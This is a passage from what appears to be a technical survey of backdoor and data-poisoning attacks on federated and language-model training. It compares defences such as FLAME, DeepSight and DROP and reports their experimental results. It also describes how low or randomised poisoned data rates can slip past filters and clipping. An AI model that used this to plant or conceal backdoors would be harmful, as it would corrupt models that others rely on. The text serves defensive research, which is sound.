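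In the larger models, the effect mostly disappeared after clean fine-tuning. In the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, the rise fell from 19.0 to 2.6 points at a poisoned share of 0.1%.

For damage to a model's general quality, the share is the more natural measure. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained language models with different shares $\varepsilon$ of corrupted text. The relative rise in perplexity on clean text approximately followed

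$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and how long it has trained. In a smooth problem, theory gives $a=2$. Poison moves the parameters by a distance proportional to $\varepsilon$, and near the bottom of the loss curve the cost of a small move grows with its square. Halving the share would then cut the damage to a quarter. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. As a hypothesis, Halder and colleagues suggest that the loss is nearly flat in some directions and that training ends before the model has moved all the way along them. They did not fix the amount of poison while varying the clean data, so their formula describes the effect of the share without ruling out a role for the count.

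### Why the same count can fail in a federation

Part of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different attacks. The centralized experiments with a constant number of poisoned samples used triggers, while many of the federated experiments in which poisoning had little effect used wrong labels, which clean data counteract. The rest may come from where clean data enter the calculation.

Suppose that central training and a client's local training use the same learning rate $\eta$ and batch size $B$. Each time training reaches a poisoned sample, it pushes the model by an amount proportional to $\eta/B$. In central training, the model keeps the whole push. In a federation of $m$ equal clients, averaging reduces it to

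$$\frac{1}{m}\cdot\frac{\eta}{B}$$

Adding clean text to a central corpus adds training steps but leaves the batch size $B$ unchanged, so each poisoned sample affects its step as much as before. In the logistic model, too, central training needs roughly the same number of poisoned samples whatever their share, as long as nothing weakens the backdoor. By contrast, adding clean clients to every federated round increases the number of clients per round, $m$, and reduces the effect of each poisoned update.

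Federated clients partly make up for this by reusing their data. In the running example, five of 100 clients hold 50 poisoned samples each. If every client makes one pass over its data per round, 100 rounds give the same total push as one central pass over all 250 samples. A phone that takes part only once, in a round with 500 clients, doesn't get to reuse its data, so even 250 poisoned samples give only half the push of a single sample in central training.

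This arithmetic ignores forgetting and assumes that the effects of small updates add up. It also does not establish 250 as a universal threshold. One malicious doodle client had 242 poisoned drawings and about a tenth of the weight for 50 rounds, which works out to nearly 1,200 samples in one central pass, but its backdoor's success rate barely rose above the background rate.

The table separates what experiments have measured from what remains inference when their results are applied to federated training.

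| What differs | Measured | Inference for federated training |
|---|---|---|
| Number of poisoned steps | A language model needed more poisoned samples when they were packed into fewer steps. | An attack should need enough rounds as well as enough samples, because the global model changes only once per round. |
| Weight per step | With plain averaging, each client's update counts only in proportion to its weight. | Adding clean clients to each round should weaken a backdoor even if the poison count stays the same. |
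| Client sampling | Backdoors in federated models faded at very different speeds after attacks stopped. | Long gaps between malicious clients should raise the number of samples needed. |
| Clipping | Hu and colleagues limited the gradient of each whole batch, and their backdoors could still survive. | A limit on each client's update should make extra poison on one client less useful. |
| Opposing clean data | True statements about capitals corrected false ones, while unrelated text did not. | Honest clients should counter flipped labels much more than an unusual trigger. |

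### A federated test with a fixed count

A federated experiment could keep the 250 poisoned samples and add clean data in three ways. It would start from the running example, in which 100 clients, five of them compromised, hold 500 samples each and all take part in 100 rounds. Each change below makes the dataset ten times as large and cuts the overall poisoned share from 0.5% to 0.05%.

| Change | Poisoned data rate | Weight of each compromised client when it takes part | Total poisoned push |
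|---|---|---|---|
| 900 more clean clients, all in every round | 10% | 0.1% | Falls to a tenth |
| 900 more clean clients, 100 drawn per round, for 1,000 rounds | 10% | 1% | Same on average, with longer gaps |
| 5,000 samples per client instead of 500 | 1% | 1% | Same, with more clean steps in each round |

Attack success should stay the same in all three cases if only the count matters, and fall equally in all three if only the overall share matters. Averaging should cause a large fall in the first case and little change in the other two. A fall in the second case would suggest forgetting between rounds, and a fall in the third would suggest that clean steps within a client erase the poison before the client sends its update.

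The third case tests the poisoned data rate most directly, because the rate drops from 10% to 1% while the number of poisoned samples and the clients' weights stay fixed. To keep the weights fixed, the clean samples would have to go to every client. If only the compromised clients received them, a server that weights clients by size would give those clients more influence. If the attack flips labels instead of using a trigger, all three changes should weaken it, because each adds correctly labelled examples of the attacked class.

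## What defences do to low-rate attacks

A server that removes conspicuous updates gives attackers a reason to poison less of their data, which weakens the attack. In a federation fine-tuning a language model, Chen and colleagues found that mean backdoor success under plain averaging rose from 38% to 75% as the poisoned data rate increased. Rieger and colleagues call this trade-off between stealth and strength the adversary's dilemma. Their defence, DeepSight, and Nguyen and colleagues' FLAME both exploit it. They first filter out the updates that stand out, then limit the influence of the rest by clipping, which shortens any update longer than a set bound. FLAME also adds random noise to the averaged model.

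Clipping does little against attackers who only poison a small share of their data. In the hundred-client example, five attackers with a 10% poisoned data rate move the average by about 0.02 per round. Their updates have an ordinary length, so clipping barely changes them. Clipping does prevent these attackers from multiplying their updates by ten to move the average by 0.2. Attackers who control the training itself depend less on the data rate, because they can also shape their updates in other ways.

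### How FLAME sets its limits

FLAME's filter finds a group of client updates that point in similar directions. The group must include more than half of the clients' updates, and the server discards the rest.

For clipping, the server measures the length of every update, including those it has just discarded, and uses the median as the bound:

$$S_t = \text{median}\left(\lVert u_1\rVert, \dots, \lVert u_n\rVert\right)$$

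Median clipping shrinks updates longer than the median length $S_t$ to that length and leaves the others unchanged. As long as most clients are honest, attackers cannot push the median above the length of the longest honest update. The median also falls as honest updates get shorter during training.

Nguyen and colleagues compared the median bound with fixed bounds, using a model that detects attacks in the network traffic of household devices. A fixed bound of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy to zero. A fixed bound of 10 let the backdoor succeed every time once the poisoned data rate reached 35%. The median bound kept backdoor success at zero and main-task accuracy high.

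Finally, the server averages the remaining updates and adds independent random noise to every parameter of the new global model. The noise has standard deviation

$$\sigma_t = \lambda S_t, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln\frac{1.25}{\delta}}$$

The formula comes from differential privacy, a framework for limiting how much a few training samples can affect a model. Smaller $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ mean a stricter limit. Nguyen and colleagues argue that a model cannot have learned a backdoor from the poisoned samples if it barely depends on them.

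The theoretical guarantee is weak at the settings they used. Their $\varepsilon$ was 395 for intrusion detection and 3,705 for images. Differential privacy lets the probability of an outcome change by a factor of up to $e^\varepsilon$, which is about $10^{171}$ for the smaller value, so the limit rules out almost nothing. Their formal argument also covers only linear models. The evidence for adding noise is therefore experimental.

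In those experiments, $\lambda$ was 0.01 for intrusion detection, so the noise in any one direction was only 1% of the clipping bound, too small to cancel a large change in that direction. But the network has about 507,000 parameters, and the total length of the noise across all of them is about seven times the bound. This might disable a weakly learned backdoor that depends on small changes to many weights, while honest clients' training repairs the damage to the main task.

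The next table shows how much noise the intrusion detector needed when 40 of 100 clients were malicious. With the filter in place, the backdoor did not work at any of these noise levels.

| Noise, standard deviation | Backdoor success, noise alone | Accuracy, noise alone | Accuracy, filter and noise | Accuracy, all three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 80.5% | 100.0% |
| 0.08 | 3.5% | 66.7% | 66.7% | 100.0% |
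| 0.10 | 0.0% | 54.2% | 66.1% | 87.6% |

Noise alone stopped the backdoor completely only when there was enough of it to almost halve accuracy. Combined with the filter and clipping, a tenth of that noise stopped the backdoor without reducing accuracy.

### Random rates from 5% to 20%

Attackers who all use the same poisoned data rate can form a separate group that a filter recognises. In 2022, Nguyen and colleagues tested whether varying the rate would close the gap between malicious and honest updates. They compromised 80 of 200 clients in the intrusion-detection federation and gave each one a random rate between 5% and 20%.

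The paper defines "true positive rate" as the share of discarded clients that were malicious, which is usually called precision. The client counts below follow from that definition and the published percentages.

| | Filter alone | All three steps |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious clients discarded | 0 of 80 | about 5 of 80 |
| Honest clients discarded | about 80 of 120 | about 83 of 120 |
| Malicious share of the remaining clients | about 67% | about 67% |
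| Backdoor success | 100% | 0% |
| Main-task accuracy | 92% | 100% |

The filter helped the attackers by discarding only honest clients, which raised the malicious share of the remaining clients from 40% to about two thirds. The malicious clients had poisoned 12.5% of their data on average, so the overall poisoned share rose from 5% to about 8%.

Low rates were clearly harmful once the server averaged these updates. But attackers outnumbered honest clients two to one in the average that produced the 100% success rate, and a plain average over all 200 clients might have produced a lower rate.

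Clipping and noise then stopped the backdoor even though nearly all the attackers were still taking part. The test added both steps at once, so it does not show how much each contributed. In most of the paper's experiments, the attackers also enlarged their updates. If they did so here, clipping may account for much of the effect, and the result would be less relevant to attackers who only poison data.

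### DeepSight, layer by layer

DeepSight's filter checks for training data dominated by a few labels and evaluates similar clients as a group. DeepSight then clips updates to the median length, as FLAME does, but adds no noise.

Rieger and colleagues ran a very similar test, again with 80 malicious clients out of 200 and poisoned data rates from 5% to 20%. Their filter accepted 19 malicious clients, all with very low rates, and rejected the other 61. It rejected no honest clients. The malicious share of the average fell to about 14%, and the backdoor never worked.

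Rieger and colleagues varied the poisoned data rate from 5% to 100% with 25 attackers. The filter missed all 25 at a rate of 5%, and six at both 8% and 10%. Backdoor success was zero at every rate, so even the attacks that the filter missed failed. In tests on three types of device, clipping alone stopped the backdoor at low rates but not at high ones. They conclude that an attacker facing clipping needs a rate of at least 20% for a strong effect, which is high enough for the filter to detect.

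Another experiment tested each layer separately. The attackers wanted the detector to accept traffic from Mirai, malware that takes over connected devices. Mirai works in phases, such as scanning for new victims and flooding a website with requests. A backdoor that covers more phases is more complex. The poisoned data rate was 65% throughout. The table shows backdoor success after ten rounds, averaged over nine types of device.

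| Defence | 1 phase | 2 phases | 3 phases | 4 phases | 13 phases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 80.3% | 48.2% | 41.7% | 43.9% |
| Clipping only | 87.5% | 56.2% | 31.2% | 13.9% | 11.5% |
| Filter only | 0.0% | 7.4% | 41.5% | 30.4% | 42.9% |
| Both | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 1.1% |

The filter stopped the simplest backdoor completely but had almost no effect on the most complex one, whose training data looked more varied. Clipping was more effective against complex backdoors because they need long updates even before the attacker enlarges them. Attackers could therefore avoid one defence only by becoming more vulnerable to the other. The experiment varied complexity at a high poisoned data rate, so the evidence on low rates comes from the other tests.

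### Low rates that outlast the defences

Ten rounds give small shifts little time to add up. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *DROP*, tested attacks that begin with the first round of training, and compared defences over 200 rounds. They used much lower poisoned data rates of 1.25%, 2.5% and 5%. (They divide the poisoned samples by the clean ones, so their 5% is 4.8% by the definition used here.)

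In the main CIFAR-10 experiment, 20% of the 50 clients were malicious, and the server picked half of all clients each round. The attackers added a trigger to pictures from only one class, such as planes, and relabelled them as another, such as horses. If the 50,000 training images were split equally, a poisoned data rate of 1.25% means about 12 poisoned images per malicious client, or about 125 in total, which is 0.25% of all training images. At this rate, the backdoor worked 85.5% of the time without a defence.

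The setting favoured the attacker because Syros and colleagues first tried many combinations of learning rate, batch size and number of local passes, then kept ten in which, without defences, the backdoor succeeded at least 85% of the time and main-task accuracy was at least 80%. Other combinations weakened the attack, especially those with high learning rates and many local passes. The results therefore show that a 1.25% rate can be dangerous under ordinary-looking training settings, but not that it usually is.

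The table gives backdoor success in one of these ten settings, with IID data. FLARE scores clients by how their models represent inputs internally, and FLIP has honest clients reconstruct likely triggers and train their models to resist them. "Median" takes the middle value of each parameter across clients.

| Defence | Rate 1.25% | Rate 2.5% | Rate 5% | Main-task accuracy at 1.25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
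| None | 85.5% | 96.6% | 98.4% | 87.55% |
| FLAME | 88.7% | 96.8% | 99.4% | 84.86% |
| FLARE | 92.5% | 75.8% | 3.5% | 85.06% |
| FLIP | 53.4% | 73.4% | 48.8% | 83.09% |
| FLTrust | 90.4% | 96.7% | 98.1% | 87.93% |
| Median | 95.3% | 96.3% | 98.8% | 87.48% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.0% | 97.5% | 98.6% | 85.96% |
| DROPlet | 91.3% | 0.1% | 0.9% | 87.49% |
| DROP | 1.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% | 76.05% |

Small differences in this comparison mean little, because the undefended attack at 1.25% succeeded 85.5% of the time here but 93.9% of the time during the search for settings, even though the training settings were the same.

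FLAME's failure seems to contradict the random-rate test, in which it stopped the backdoor. Duration may explain part of the difference. Syros and colleagues found that FLAME and FLIP limited backdoor success at first, but success later rose and varied widely between rounds, as we would expect if small shifts pass the filter and the clipping bound each round and accumulate. The data also matter. On handwritten characters, FLAME kept backdoor success to 5% at the 1.25% rate. That protection depended on how many clients were malicious. In a different training setting, at a 2.5% rate, backdoor success under FLAME was 2.5% with a fifth of the clients malicious and 89.5% with two fifths.

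DROP has three stages. The server first splits the updates into two groups by distance and treats the smaller group as suspicious. It then records which clients land in that group, because attackers can outnumber honest clients in some rounds. (If 40 of 100 clients are malicious and the server draws 20, this happens in about 10% of rounds, rather than the paper's estimate of one third.) Finally, the server excludes clients with a bad record from the average.

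The third stage, knowledge distillation, replaces the global model with a copy. A second network generates artificial images from a small set of clean ones, and the copy learns to match the average output of the accepted clients' models on the artificial images. These images are unlikely to contain the trigger, so the copy has little chance to learn the response to it.

DROPlet leaves out this last stage, so its results show when grouping and record-keeping are enough. Backdoor success fell from 91.3% to 0.1% when the poisoned data rate rose from 1.25% to 2.5%, which suggests that the updates became distinguishable between those two rates. Against Chameleon, an attack that makes the network represent poisoned images more like clean ones, DROPlet still failed at 2.5% and succeeded only at 5%. The rate at which an attacker becomes detectable therefore depends on both the attack and the federation.

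Uneven data remained a problem even for the full defence. At the 1.25% rate on CIFAR-10, backdoor success under DROP was 1.3% with IID data but 80.6% when clients' data differed only slightly, and about 90% when they differed more. DROPlet had failed even with IID data, so the distillation must have stopped working. On handwritten characters, DROP kept success below 5% except with the most uneven data, where it reached 16.5%.

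FLAME appeared to do better on uneven CIFAR-10 data, with 0% backdoor success in one setting, but only because the model had not learned anything. Its main-task accuracy was 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

### What the protection costs

DROP's imperfect copying lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy by about 11.5 percentage points, with or without an attack. On handwritten characters, accuracy hardly changed. DROP took about two hours per run, compared with 30 minutes for DROPlet.

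Noise also lowers accuracy, by an amount that depends on how much the server needs to add. In Nguyen and colleagues' comparison on CIFAR-10, a defence that used only clipping and noise stopped the backdoor but lowered accuracy from 92.2% to 78.9%. FLAME, which needed less noise because it filtered first, reached 91.9%. The filter, clipping bound and noise must also suit one another. When the same team combined a simpler filter with a fixed bound and fixed noise, the backdoor still worked 51.9% of the time and accuracy was only 60.2%.

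Clipping at the median shortens up to half of the updates every round, even when nobody is attacking. A client whose data differ from the rest may send a long update because the model has the most to learn from its data, and clipping reduces that client's influence.

Filters can exclude such a client altogether. In FLAME's main tests, honest clients made up about 78% of the clients it discarded in word prediction, 76% in image classification and 40% in intrusion detection. Overall accuracy barely fell, but it can stay high while the model works poorly for the people whose data the server keeps discarding.

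The loss of accuracy is easier to see when the filter runs from the start of training. Rieger and colleagues trained an intrusion detector from scratch with no attackers. Accuracy with Krum stopped rising at 60%, because Krum always picks an update typical of the majority. DeepSight slowed training slightly, but its accuracy soon came close to that of the undefended model. Across 24 types of device under attack, DeepSight's average accuracy was 96.5%, compared with 97.2% for the undefended model. The gap was much larger for one brand of light bulb, at 83.7% compared with 100%.

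### When every client holds a little poison

These filters and clipping bounds judge normal behaviour by the majority of clients. If every client has a poisoned data rate of 2%, FLAME's largest group consists of poisoned updates, and the server also calculates the median update length from poisoned updates. DeepSight compares each client's label count with half the median count, which also comes from poisoned clients.

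Clipping also becomes less effective as more clients are poisoned. As with the stealth limit, poisoned clients can move the average by at most their share of it multiplied by the clipping bound, $S_t$. That is 5% of $S_t$ if 5 of 100 clients are poisoned, but all of $S_t$ if all 100 are, so the limit no longer separates the poisoned clients' influence from anyone else's. Nguyen and colleagues found that FLAME failed once more than half of the clients were malicious, much as Krum and FreqFed did in Zhao and colleagues' experiments.

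Honest clients can still inspect their own data, but a single client may have too few samples to identify the unusual ones. *ProtegoFed* shows this with GraCeFul, a method designed for central training that groups samples by the gradients they produce. Ten clients, with IID data and a poisoned data rate of 10%, each applied GraCeFul to their own samples.

The table's third column shows the estimated poisoned data rate after each client removes every sample it flagged. The estimate is based on the published detection scores, as if they covered all clients' samples together.

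| Model and trigger | Poisoned samples found | Estimated rate left | Backdoor success before | Backdoor success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, inserted word | 48.8% | 8.0% | 99.8% | 86.3% |
| Llama, inserted sentence | 47.4% | 7.9% | 98.9% | 91.7% |
| Vicuna, inserted word | 65.9% | 4.2% | 95.9% | 40.5% |
| Vicuna, inserted sentence | 79.1% | 2.4% | 91.2% | 22.0% |

When the clients found half of the poisoned samples, the poisoned data rate fell by only about a fifth, because they also threw away many clean samples. After they found 79% of the poisoned samples, the backdoor still worked on more than a fifth of inputs.

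ProtegoFed improves on this by letting clients pool what they learn without sharing their data. Each client groups its samples by gradient and sends the server only the centre of its main group. The server then groups these centres to give clients with little data, or with mostly poisoned data, a reference from the whole federation. In the paper's tests, clients found nearly all the poisoned samples, and backdoor success fell almost to zero.

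The check happens once, before training, and adds no noise to the model. A malicious client could keep its poisoned samples, so a federation that faces both malicious clients and honest clients with poisoned data would need to inspect data at the clients and filter updates at the server. ProtegoFed supports this combination.
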